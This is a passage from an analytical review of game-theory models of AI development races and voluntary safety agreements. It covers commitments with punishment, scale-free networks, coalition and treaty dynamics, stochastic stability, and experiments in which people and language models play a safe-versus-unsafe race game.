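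| Punishing member | Yes | Safe if the rival also commits, otherwise unsafe | Yes |
| Passive member | Yes | Safe if the rival also commits, otherwise unsafe | No |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe | No |
| Safe outsider | No | Always safe | No |
| Unsafe outsider | No | Always unsafe | No |

The strategy that prevails depends on the disaster risk. Unsafe outsiders prevail when the risk is low, members who punish prevail in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe outsiders prevail at higher risks. Commitments therefore reduce unsafe development where it harms developers as a group, but not where it benefits them.

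The payoffs explain the first two results. A member that meets an unsafe outsider races too, so it earns as much as the outsider. A member that meets another member earns 51 points per round, minus any points deducted for arranging the commitment. At a risk of 60 percent, two unsafe outsiders earn only 30.8 each, so developers copy the members. At 10 percent, they earn 69 each, so the agreement dies out. A regulator doesn't have to know the risk for this to work. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) presents voluntary agreements as a way to get around the lack of risk data that is usual when a technology is new.

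Punishment limits cheating, and works well if it is strong and reduces the punisher's own payoff only slightly. With the speeds given above, a cheat among punishing members earns less than 1 point per round when the risk is 60 percent.

If punishing a cheat lowers the punisher's speed by a full point, the punisher stops, while the cheat continues at a speed of 0.5 and finishes after 198 rounds. At the same risk, the cheat earns about 22 points per round on average and the punisher loses 1. A lone cheat still earns less than the members around it, which earn 51 from one another, but cheats earn more than members once they make up about half the population. Han and colleagues found that cheats can persist when punishing slows the punisher this much. Even so, at a risk of 60 percent, unsafe development was less common with commitments than without them for most combinations of how much punishment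 slowed the cheat and how much it slowed the punisher.

Punishment that slows a cheat by less than half a point is too weak, because the cheat remains faster than an honest member and still wins the prize. When an institution imposed the penalty instead of rivals, the commitments worked about as well, but in the dilemma zone a speed cut of half a point was less effective than a cut of one point.

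Passive members also weaken the agreement, because they leave punishment to others. As long as nobody cheats, they earn exactly as much as punishing members, so their number can grow by chance. If they replace the punishers, a cheat can earn 61 points against each of them and spread. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) describes a remedy from earlier work on commitments, in which the developer that proposes a deal also sets the compensation a cheat must pay. Enough compensation drives out fake commitments, but the scheme succeeds only if the cost of arranging the deal is small compared with the benefit of cooperation.

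These results are encouraging for voluntary agreements, though members in the model have unusual powers. They notice a breach after one round and can reduce a cheat's speed by two thirds. Few AI companies could slow a rival that much. Han and colleagues suggest legal contracts as an alternative, but if a court enforces the contract, only the decision to sign is voluntary.

All developers in the model also face the same risk and know their average payoffs. If they disagreed about the risk, the less worried one would decide the outcome, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A developer that estimates the risk at 10 percent expects 69 points from mutual racing and 51 from mutual safety, so it refuses to commit.

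### Whether well-connected developers can carry safety to the rest

In the models described so far, any developer can compete with any other. Real companies differ in how many markets they compete in and how many other companies watch them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the race game on networks, where developers compete with and copy only their neighbours.

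On a grid where each developer has four neighbours, the results were almost the same as before. But on scale-free networks, where most developers have few links and a few hubs have many, unsafe development became less common at almost all combinations of risk and speed in short races. The dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear. The effect was stronger when a developer's neighbours tended to be linked to one another.

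A likely reason is that a developer's payoff is the sum of what it earns from all its links. At a disaster risk of 60 percent, a hub with 20 links earns 20 × 30.8 = 616 points per round if it is unsafe and its neighbours copy it, and 20 × 51 = 1,020 if it is safe and they copy it. A neighbour with two links can earn at most 122, so it tends to copy the hub whether the hub is safe or unsafe. Safe hubs therefore end up earning more than unsafe ones, and unsafe hubs have reason to copy them.

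Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, regardless of what they earned, starting with the best connected (the hubs). In short races with a risk of 50 percent, unsafe development fell sharply as the hubs became safe, and making less connected developers safe reduced it little further. At a risk of 10 percent, the decline was more gradual. In very long races, making only the largest hub permanently safe (0.1 percent of the population) was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where unsafe development would have earned developers more.

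But the advantage of scale-free networks almost disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links. The result depends on whether developers copy the company with the largest total profit or the one that earns the most per market. A small laboratory may reasonably suspect that a much larger company's profits come from its size and not from its safety policy.

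The permanently safe hubs also have to keep to safe practices when doing so costs them money. In the three-lab race model, a company with a large existing business had more reason than a start-up to slow down. If other companies also copy such a company, there would be two reasons to recruit it first.

### Groups and treaties that gain or lose members

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) used the same imitation rule to study when AI researchers adopt voluntary ethics guidelines. Their model sorts 100 researchers at random into groups, such as laboratories. Anyone who adopts the guidelines gives up a share *c* of their endowment. If too few members of a group adopt them, everyone in that group, including the adopters, loses a share *m* of their endowment with perceived probability *r*.

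Adopting protects a researcher only if their own decision brings the group up to the required number. On average, it pays if

(chance of being decisive) × *r* × *m* > *c*

Suppose half of all researchers have adopted the guidelines, each group needs half its members to adopt them, and *r* × *m* is 0.5. In a group of four, a researcher is decisive if exactly one of the other three adopts, which has a 37.5 percent chance of happening. A researcher therefore gains by adopting if doing so takes less than 19 percent of the endowment. In a group of twenty, the chance of being decisive is 17.6 percent, and the limit falls to 9 percent. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend seeking agreement in small groups.

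They also recommend keeping the burden low, letting people choose their groups so that willing cooperators can find one another, and not bundling many demands into one agreement. Their model assumes that everyone who adopts the guidelines follows them.

Only the product of *r* and *m* matters in the model, so a 1 percent chance of losing everything counts the same as a certain loss of 1 percent. Researchers who dislike gambles would care more about the first. They also respond to the danger they perceive, whether or not they are right. LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it, but developers that discover an exaggeration may take the next warning less seriously.

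The conclusion about small groups comes from earlier work on climate change and other collective risks. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, studied how cooperation evolves when people contribute to avoid future losses. In this kind of model, conditions for cooperation are most favourable in small groups that face a high risk. According to *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (2021), cooperation collapses when the risk of failure is low, but locally organised sanctions can still help, and can work better than a global institution.

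Small groups may be much less useful against a shared hazard. In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, a group that reaches its target is safe even if every other group fails. But if six AI developers formed three pairs and two pairs met their targets, those two would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by the third. The model therefore suits standards that mainly protect the group that follows them, such as a laboratory's research practices, better than it suits restraint in developing frontier AI.

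Growing danger will not necessarily bring developers together. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) models how the level of cooperation, the risk and the cost of cooperating influence one another. Cooperation can persist in the model, but so can the worst case, in which nobody cooperates and both the risk and the cost are at their highest.

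Breton, Sbragia and Zaccour (2010), in *A Dynamic Model for International Environmental Agreements*, modeled treaty membership with replicator dynamics, in which strategies that do better than average become more common. In their model, a treaty gains members while signatories do better than outsiders and loses them while signatories do worse.

Imitation can undo an agreement that is stable in the coalition models. Among the six identical developers, the stable agreement gave each of its four members 0.5 points and each outsider 4. In the coalition models, a member decides whether to leave by considering what it would earn after its own departure. An imitator instead compares itself with what the outsiders earn now, so it leaves and the agreement collapses.

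Breton and colleagues let members give up points to punish outsiders, which can leave members better off than outsiders. Suppose members always restrain themselves, each punished outsider loses 4.5 points, and the members together lose 1 point for each outsider they punish. With four members, each member gets 0 and each outsider gets −0.5, so the agreement grows until all six developers have joined and get 2.5 each. With two members, each member gets −3.5 and each outsider gets −2.5, so the agreement disappears. The tipping point is three members, so developers that want such an agreement would need four founding members before they started punishing anyone.

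*Evolutionary Farsightedness in International Environmental Agreements* (2013), a model with the same replicator dynamics, also finds that agreements form more easily when countries consider how their decisions will affect future membership. However, *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* describes a trade-off between narrow agreements that demand a lot and last, and broad ones that demand little and end sooner.

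### Are a handful of laboratories an imitating population?

An obvious objection to these models is that only a few companies are at the frontier of AI. They know one another, employ strategists and lawyers, and can negotiate, so they hardly resemble 100 developers that meet at random and copy whoever earns more. A stationary distribution also describes behavior over the very long run, and the race may end before then.

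The small number of developers changes the results only moderately. At a disaster risk of 60 percent, with the same payoffs and *β* = 0.1, an unsafe newcomer has an 87 percent chance of taking over a safe population of six developers, compared with 65 percent in a population of 100. In a small industry, an unsafe developer noticeably lowers its rivals' payoffs, which makes its own payoff look better by comparison. The disaster risk above which safety spreads more readily than unsafety rises from 78 to 83 percent.

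At a risk of 90 percent, safety is the long-run outcome with either 100 developers or six, but a population that starts out unsafe can also switch much sooner when it is small. Among 100 developers, a single safe newcomer converts everyone about once in 6,600 attempts, because safety has the higher payoff only when about 18 developers practise it. Among six, the newcomer succeeds about one time in seven.

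The best reply to the objection is that the imitators can be individuals or teams rather than whole companies. In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, they are individual researchers grouped into laboratories. Research teams, suppliers and smaller developers are numerous, and they may well copy practices whose effects they can't calculate. Models of deliberate choice seem more suitable for the few leading companies. LaCroix and Mohseni regard their results as tentative hypotheses that need to be combined with empirical evidence.

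A more serious problem is that developers can copy only what they see. The race game uses average payoffs, which already include the losses from disasters. But at a risk of 60 percent, an unsafe developer that beats a safe one and escapes disaster earns 152 points per round, while its rival earns 0.6. Anyone who watches them before a disaster has happened will conclude that unsafe development earns more, however high the risk. Developers can learn the true average from one another's failures if accidents are frequent, but not if the catastrophe has never occurred. LaCroix and Mohseni avoid this difficulty by including perceived risk in the payoffs, but their model doesn't cover how researchers come to perceive that risk.

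## Which outcome survives mistakes: stochastic stability

Some agreements are worth joining only if enough others join. "Nobody joins" and "everybody joins" are then both equilibria. To choose between them, economists assume that players usually choose the best reply to what others are doing but occasionally make a mistake. They work out how many mistakes it takes to leave each equilibrium. The equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave is stochastically stable, which means the population spends almost all its time there when mistakes are very rare.

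The method goes back to two papers. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, modelled players who know only some of what others have done and respond to that. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, modelled a finite population in which successful strategies spread while some players keep changing strategy at random. For an AI developer, a "mistake" could be a misjudged decision, an experiment or a new chief executive's change of course.

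The papers in this section are about games in general, so the examples with AI developers adapt their methods. The AI race models of Han and colleagues also rely on rare random changes of strategy, but the developers in those models copy rivals instead of choosing best replies.

In the coordination game where one developer's restraint protects nobody, a developer restrains itself only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose each of 100 developers plays this game with all the others. If all of them are racing, 67 must restrain themselves by mistake before restraint becomes the best reply for the rest, but if all are restraining themselves, 34 mistakes are enough to make racing the best reply. Joint racing is therefore stochastically stable, although joint restraint would be better for everyone. Game theorists call joint racing the risk-dominant equilibrium, because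 racing is the safer choice for a player that has no idea what the others will do.

### How many mistakes an agreement can survive

*Evolution and Long Run Equilibria in Coordination Games* (1997) applied the approach of Mailath and colleagues to games that the whole population plays at once. An agreement among six developers is a game of this kind. Suppose a developer loses 1 point by joining, and each member receives 3 points if at least *m* developers join. A member therefore gets 2 points if the agreement succeeds and −1 if it fails. An outsider always gets 0 because only members receive the benefit, which could be access to shared test facilities.

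Developers reconsider one at a time. Each joins if at least *m* − 1 others are members at that moment, and stays out or leaves if there are fewer.

| Members required (*m*) | Mistakes to leave "nobody joins" | Mistakes to leave "everybody joins" | Outcome that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | Agreement |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | Agreement |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | Refusal |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | Refusal |

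Suppose the agreement needs three members. If nobody has joined and two developers join by mistake, a third gets 2 points by joining, and the rest can follow. The two could also leave before a third joins, since each sees only one other member, so two mistakes make the change possible but not certain. If everybody has joined and three leave by mistake, the other three are still enough, so they stay and those who left return. The remaining members have a reason to leave only if a fourth developer also leaves by mistake.

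The number of mistakes matters so much because the probabilities multiply. If a developer makes a mistake one time in 100, the chance of two particular mistakes in a row is one in 10,000, and the chance of four is one in 100 million. The ratio between these two chances grows without limit as mistakes become rarer.

When the agreement needs four members, a single unusual developer decides the outcome. If one developer always joins, perhaps because it is so worried that it would restrain itself even if no one else did, starting the agreement takes two mistakes by the others and ending it takes three, so the agreement lasts. If one developer never joins, because it values the benefit at less than 1 point, starting the agreement takes three mistakes and ending it takes only two, so refusal lasts.

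In the coalition models, requiring all six developers to sign gave each a reason to join, because each was pivotal. In this model, the same requirement makes the agreement as fragile as possible, because a single mistake can undo it. Thresholds can still be useful. *Evolution, Teamwork and Collective Action* (Myatt and Wallace, 2009) found that the best designs for a public good provide nothing when combined effort falls below some threshold, even though such designs create several equilibria. But the required number of members needs to leave room for mistakes.

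The number of mistakes needed also changes if outsiders benefit from the agreement, as they do when restraint lowers a shared hazard. Once *m* developers have joined, nobody else has a reason to join, so the agreement has no spare members. Forming it takes *m* − 1 mistakes and breaking it takes one, so refusal lasts whenever the agreement requires three or more members.

### When costly mistakes are rarer

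So far, a developer has been equally likely to make any mistake, however much it loses. Under the logit rule, the more a mistake would lose it, the less often it makes that mistake. The rule uses the same formula as the imitation rule, but the developer compares its own options instead of comparing itself with a rival. If *β* is 2, it has a 12 percent chance of making a mistake that loses it 1 point and a 1.8 percent chance of making one that loses it 2 points.

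When mistakes are very rare, the outcome now depends on the total number of points that developers must lose by mistake. A developer loses 1 point by joining too early and 2 by leaving a successful agreement. If four must join, building the agreement takes three mistakes, for a total of 3 points, and breaking it also takes three, for a total of 6. The agreement therefore wins instead of tying with refusal. If five must join, building and breaking the agreement each take a total of 4 points, so refusal no longer wins.

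Myatt and Wallace (2003), in *Evolution in Teams*, gave mistakes a different origin. In their model, costs and benefits fluctuate around their averages, so a developer that acts against its usual interest may be responding to a temporary change in its own situation. If the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, the difficulty of each mistake rises with the square of the points lost. Their project benefits everyone, and it succeeds in the long run if

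(*v* − *c*)² > (*m* − 1)*c*²

where *v* is the benefit and *c* the average cost. (This assumes that costs and net benefits fluctuate equally.) With *v* at 3 and *c* at 1, the left side is 4, so the project succeeds if it requires three or four members but not if it requires six.

Whether the agreement among the six developers lasts depends heavily on how they make mistakes, as the table shows. Each cell lists the numbers of required members at which the agreement lasts.

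| How mistakes arise | Only members benefit | Everyone benefits |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes equally likely | 2 or 3 (tie at 4) | None (tie at 2) |
| Logit rule | 2 to 4 (tie at 5) | 2 (tie at 3) |
| Normally distributed fluctuations | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 (tie at 5) |

A developer's risk preference matters more under the logit rule than when all mistakes are equally likely. If they are equally likely, a developer that values the benefit at 30 points leaves by mistake as often as one that values it at 3. Under the logit rule, the more worried developer, which values the benefit at 30, almost never leaves by mistake.

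Even with greater worry, projects that would benefit everyone may still fail. In *Production Targets and Free Disposal in the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Myatt and Wallace, 2005), a single formula, called a potential function, determines long-run behaviour under the logit rule. In the example, its value is 0 if nobody joins and 3 − *m* if the project succeeds with *m* members. If four must join, success would give the six developers 14 points in total, but they keep refusing because the formula gives success a value of −1, which is below the 0 for nobody joining. The formula counts the 3-point benefit only once, although all six developers receive it.

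The rules of an agreement can also make some mistakes rarer than others. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (Newton, 2008) cites a proof by Bergin and Lipman (1996) that any stable outcome can be the one that lasts, given suitable differences in error rates. Suppose a developer joins by mistake one time in 100, but leaving requires approval from two officials, who each err independently at that same rate. A mistaken departure is then as rare as two mistaken decisions to join. If only members benefit and four must join, this difference breaks the tie that occurs at equal error rates, and the agreement is the outcome that lasts. A slow procedure for leaving could therefore make an agreement sturdier without changing anyone's payoff.

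But the proof also makes the method less useful for prediction. Without evidence about how developers err, a modeller can get almost any answer by choosing the error rates.

### When one reluctant developer spoils the outcome

A reluctant developer does the most harm when the agreement has few members beyond the minimum it needs. Suppose only members benefit, all six developers follow the logit rule, and one of them values the benefit at 1.5 points instead of 3. That developer gains half a point from a successful agreement, so it has reason to join if the others do, but it loses only that half point if it leaves by mistake.

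If five must join, mistakes that lose developers a total of 2.5 points are now enough to break the agreement, because the reluctant developer loses 0.5 by leaving and another loses 2. Building the agreement still takes mistakes totaling 4 points. The two outcomes tied without a reluctant developer, but with one, the outcome that survives is no agreement. If four must join, breaking the agreement takes 4.5 points and building it takes 3, so the agreement survives. It would survive even if the reluctant developer never joined, because the other five would have to lose 4 points by mistake to break it.

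Myatt and Wallace studied what happens when a reluctant developer, which they call a "bad apple", joins the pool of possible contributors to a project that benefits everyone. In one simulation from 2003, the project needed five contributors, the benefit was 4 points, and six players had an average cost of 1 point. They then added a seventh player with an average cost of 2 points. They reported that this made little difference when costs fluctuated a lot. When costs fluctuated little, the project went from succeeding almost all the time to failing most of the time. They argued that the seventh player is more likely to leave a successful team because it gives up less by leaving, and that the team then collapses.

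The rule and numbers in the paper seem to imply a much smaller effect. A player with high costs rarely joins the team, so that player rarely gets the chance to wreck it. Even at the paper's lowest level of fluctuation, the project would succeed about 99 percent of the time, compared with more than 99.9 percent without the seventh player.

A player whose situation changes often is more dangerous. Suppose the seventh player has the same average cost as the others, but its costs and net benefits vary twice as much. It often takes an ordinary member's place in the team, because it sometimes joins when nobody needs it and another member then leaves. Measured by the squares of the points lost, the difficulty of breaking the team is 3², or 9, through an ordinary member, but only (3/2)², or 2.25, through the changeable player. That player also makes a team slightly easier to build, reducing the difficulty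 from 4 to 3.25. Breaking the team is still easier than building it, so refusal lasts, even though the changeable player is no more reluctant on average than anyone else.

In a later journal article, *When Does One Bad Apple Spoil the Barrel?* (2008), Myatt and Wallace concluded that adding a bad apple can destabilise successful teams, which is a reason to limit the pool of possible contributors. So the riskiest recruit among AI developers may be a company whose policy depends on its next funding round, rather than one that openly refuses to join. But keeping such a company out of an agreement doesn't stop it from developing dangerous systems.

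### Developers that move together

The standard method leaves out the possibility that developers may talk to one another. Newton illustrates the problem with one of Young's examples, in which two parties must settle on the same terms or get nothing. The possible terms give them 5 and 1 points, 3 points each, or 1 and 5 points. The unequal terms can collapse once a sixth of the recent actions a party remembers are mistakes, because the party with 1 point has little to lose by trying something else. The equal terms can collapse only when that share reaches three-eighths, so the method favours them.

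Newton then lets several players compete to deal with one player on the other side. Under the method, the single player's terms get worse as the number of competitors grows, although competition should improve them. One reason is that the method treats a profitable joint change by two players as two separate mistakes. If each mistake has a probability of 1 percent, the joint change has a probability of 1 in 10,000, even though both players want it. Newton therefore gives profitable joint moves more weight than unprofitable mistakes by single players.

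This reverses the result for the six developers when only members benefit and five must join. Under equal error rates, refusal lasts because four developers would have to join by mistake to end it. But five developers can agree to join at the same moment without anyone making a mistake, since each gets 2 points instead of 0. The agreement is then a strong Nash equilibrium, which means that no group of developers can all gain by changing their choices together.

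Avrachenkov and Singh (2015), in *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium*, modelled players who form groups at random and change strategies together whenever everyone in the group would gain. They proved that every strong Nash equilibrium is stochastically stable. In the coordination game between two developers, joint restraint is the only strong Nash equilibrium, so it replaces joint racing as the stochastically stable outcome. Among the six developers, full membership is stochastically stable at every threshold from two to six.

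Avrachenkov and Singh also proved that closed cycles are stochastically stable. A closed cycle is a set of outcomes that players keep moving through because some group always gains from the next step. Their example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two developers that are both racing gain by agreeing to restrain themselves, but each then gains by racing again, and once both race, they have reason to make a new agreement. Negotiation lets them change course together, but it does not remove the gain from free riding, so they repeatedly make and break agreements.

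The result also depends on how easily groups form. In the model, any group can form, even one of all the players, and a mistake by a large group can be as likely as one by a single player. Newton instead assumes that larger groups find it harder to agree, which seems more realistic, and suggests that this may explain why revolutionary movements tend to be short-lived, since starting one takes a large group but small groups can then divert it from its intended purpose. An AI agreement that needed every leading developer to move at once could likewise be hard to start and easy for a few members to undo.

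### Waiting longer than the industry will exist

A stochastically stable outcome may take too long to arrive to help predict what AI developers will do. Suppose only members benefit, all mistakes are equally likely, and each of the six developers reconsiders once a quarter on average. The table gives the average time until enough of them have joined, starting with no members.

| Chance of a mistake | Three must join | Four must join |
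|---|---|---|
| 1% | 135 years | 8,800 years |
| 5% | 7 years | 87 years |
| 10% | 2.4 years | 14 years |

In the three-lab race model, by comparison, racing labs finished in 18 months. At a 1 percent error rate, the agreement that requires three members is certain to form eventually and would then last more than a million years on average, but the race would end long before it formed.

An agreement can also last a long time without being stochastically stable. If five of the six developers must join, refusal is the stochastically stable outcome, but an agreement that all six joined at the start would still survive for 135 years on average at the same error rate. A developer deciding whether to sign has no reason to care that refusal would prevail in the very long run.

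According to Newton, Ellison pointed out in 1993 that the wait for the stochastically stable outcome can be extremely long. It can be much shorter if each player needs to match only a few others. If 100 developers form a ring, and each gains from a common testing standard when at least one of its two neighbours uses it, a single mistaken adoption can start the spread, because the adopter's neighbours have reason to follow. If each developer reconsiders once a quarter and errs 1 percent of the time, there is about one mistaken adoption per quarter. Two times in three, a neighbour reconsiders before the first adopter drops the standard, so a lasting pair of adopters appears after about four and a half months on average.

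This reply works for standards that mainly benefit the companies using them together, such as a laboratory and its suppliers. It is weaker when the hazard is shared, as is LaCroix and Mohseni's case for small groups.

The wait is also shorter because there are few leading developers. If 30 of 60 developers had to join, 29 would have to make the same mistake at nearly the same time, and at an error rate of 1 percent the wait would be far longer than the age of the universe. With six developers, two or three mistakes may be enough.

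Higher error rates also shorten the wait, and an error rate of 10 percent may be realistic for an industry in which companies often change their policies. But predictions that assume very rare mistakes may fail at such rates, so they are most reliable when the wait is longest. In one of Myatt and Wallace's simulations, a project that benefits everyone needs ten contributors and is predicted to fail if mistakes are very rare. With more frequent mistakes, it mostly fails when there are 20 possible contributors but mostly succeeds when there are 50, because more people might join by mistake.

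Joint moves are the quickest way out. If three of the six developers have a 5 percent chance each quarter of agreeing to join together, the average wait is five years instead of 135. Newton adds that players are likely to repeat a joint move that has worked, but have no reason to repeat a mistake that left them worse off.

When mistakes are rare and joint moves are difficult, the number of founding members largely determines whether the agreement survives. Suppose it needs at least four of six developers. If four sign at the launch, the other two have reason to follow, and the agreement would last thousands of years at an error rate of 1 percent. If only two sign, both have reason to leave. If three sign, the outcome depends on who reconsiders first. A member would leave and an outsider would join, so the agreement has about an even chance of surviving.

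## Experiments with people and language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested the race game from the evolutionary models on paid volunteers. The researchers recruited 471 people online and paired them, and 340 finished. Each player ran a company that moved forward 1 step per round with safe development and 1.5 with unsafe development. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

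The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied shared the prize. Unsafe development also earned more in every round, 2.4 points instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. But the winner, unlike the loser, could then suffer a disaster that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment.

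### How people responded to the risk

Suppose each company is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe companies get 59 points each on average, which is half the prize plus one point for each of nine rounds. If one of them switched to unsafe development, it would win outright and get 121.6 points, provided it escaped disaster. Switching therefore raises its expected score only if the maximum risk is below 51.5 percent. Two unsafe companies get 68 points each before accounting for the risk of disaster, while one that switched to safety would lose the race and get 5.4. Switching to safety raises its expected score only if the maximum risk is above 92.1 percent. Between these two thresholds, it is an equilibrium for both companies to be safe and also for both to be unsafe, as in the coordination game.

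| Maximum risk | Equilibrium | Each gets if both are always safe | Each gets if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices by players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both unsafe | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | Both safe or both unsafe | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | Both safe or both unsafe | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

(The last column leaves out the first round.) Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no difference, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that it would make players act more safely. The result is consistent with the two thresholds, because both risk levels fall between them. But players didn't settle on either equilibrium. Even at 90 percent they chose unsafe development more than half the time, and two companies that always chose it would have lost almost everything.

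The evolutionary model that also includes companies copying their rival's last move fits the data less well. According to *Humans Are More Diverse*, it predicts unsafe development 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time in the three treatments. To bring the model close to the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that players often changed strategy at random and responded only weakly to payoffs.

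Players were somewhat less safe when the maximum risk was only 10 percent, but this comparison is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han added that treatment after seeing the first results, and its participants came from a different mix of countries. About 69 percent were South African, compared with 23 percent in the treatment with a 60 percent maximum risk. In regressions that controlled for the players' backgrounds and the pairing, the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

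### Falling behind

A rival's last move predicted a player's behaviour better than the level of risk did. Among players who had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 80 percent higher if the rival had just been unsafe. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind in the race raised its odds of choosing unsafe development by about a third.

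The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the regression left out the player's first move. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han had also planned a regression that allowed each pair its own general tendency towards unsafe development. In that regression, an unsafe rival raised the odds by about a third instead of 80 percent, and neither this effect nor the effect of position was quite significant. Some of the apparent reaction to the rival may therefore reflect pairs that tended to be unsafe from the start.

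The rules also gave trailing players a reason other than fear to choose unsafe development. Only a winner could suffer the disaster, so a player too far behind to win could develop unsafely and earn more in every round at no risk. A real laboratory that trails its rivals would not be protected from a catastrophe caused by its own system.

### Whether risk preferences predicted behaviour

Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice did not predict how often the player chose unsafe development. A large effect is unlikely, because even at the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, the boldest players' odds of choosing unsafe development would be only about 20 percent higher than the most cautious players'.

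The gambles measure only aversion to gambles, which is one part of a risk preference, and the largest prize was worth £1.40. Everyone in a treatment knew the same rule for calculating the risk and had the same prize to lose, so the experiment could not test whether people who believe in a greater danger, or who have more to lose, hold back more. Those differences explain much of what happens in the coalition and race models. The experiment also used a private hazard and gave players no way to make an agreement, so it tested how people race, not whether they would sign a promise to stop.

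### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played both companies in 30 races. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54 percent.

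GPT-5.4-nano and people had similar averages but played differently. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, but a weak predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's choices. The models also differed in how they responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 played unsafely almost all the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano mostly played safely at every risk level.

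Each model also behaved much more uniformly than people did. The researchers used a clustering method to sort games by their first five rounds into eleven typical patterns, leaving some unusual games unsorted. The human players showed all eleven patterns. Every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into one of three.

The study then extended the race to three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. As the number of companies rose, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent, with no steady trend for either model. These results are weak evidence on whether crowded industries race harder, because each added company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies.

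In these larger races, GPT-5-nano behaved a little like the human players. It was unsafe 33 percent of the time when in last place and 20 percent when leading. But when the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it was unsafe more often in the lead than in last place. This is probably because companies that are often unsafe move into the lead, so the leaders in those races were mostly the reckless ones.

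Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious type to the boldest raised unsafe development by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to gamble made almost no difference. A researcher who uses language models to represent a cautious laboratory and a bold one will therefore get a large difference in behaviour that comes from the researcher's own descriptions.

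It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. In another test, replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q affected its choices without changing the game. Larger models may well do better. But a model with a narrow policy that changes with a sentence of description is a poor substitute for a developer, where executives, investors and researchers argue over decisions with their own money and careers at stake.

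### People refuse agreements that let others free ride

Experiments on joining agreements come mostly from environmental and public economics. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) had groups of four play 20 rounds of a game in which each player could keep their money or contribute it to a project that benefited everyone. Before contributing, players said whether they would join an organisation that punished any member who contributed less than all their money. The organisation formed only if every volunteer then approved it. It had no power over outsiders, who could keep their money and still benefit from the project.

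Suppose each of four players has 20 points, every point contributed returns 0.4 points to each player, and the organisation is free to run. Members contribute all their points and outsiders contribute none. If nobody joins, everyone keeps 20. With three members, each member gets 24 and the outsider gets 44. With four members, everyone gets 32. Two members would get only 16 each, so an organisation needs at least three members to leave them better off. The standard theory predicts that exactly three will join, for the same reason that four of the six identical developers joined in the coalition models.

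Kosfeld and colleagues had people play in groups of four and varied the return on contributions, so that the smallest organisation worth forming had two members in one treatment and three in the other. (They give the second as 67 percent of players, but three out of four is 75 percent.) By the final rounds, 70 to 100 percent of groups had formed an organisation, and about three quarters of the organisations included all four players. Groups contributed more than in control sessions where they couldn't form an organisation, and they were better off even after paying for it.

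People therefore cooperated more than the theory predicts, but they also rejected agreements that it predicts they would accept. Volunteers often vetoed an organisation that would have left somebody out, even though every member would have gained. In the example, three players give up 4 points each to stop a fourth from getting 44. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute these vetoes to a dislike of unequal outcomes.

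This behaviour matters for participation thresholds. In the coalition models, the threat to cancel the agreement unless everybody signed was empty, but players in the experiment carried it out. Anyone who expects this has a reason to join, which helps to explain why full membership was so common. But if someone still holds out, the group may end up with no agreement instead of a partial one. People who behaved like these volunteers might well reject the stable agreement among four of the six identical developers, because its outsiders gain far more than its members, though a company that answers to shareholders might accept it anyway.

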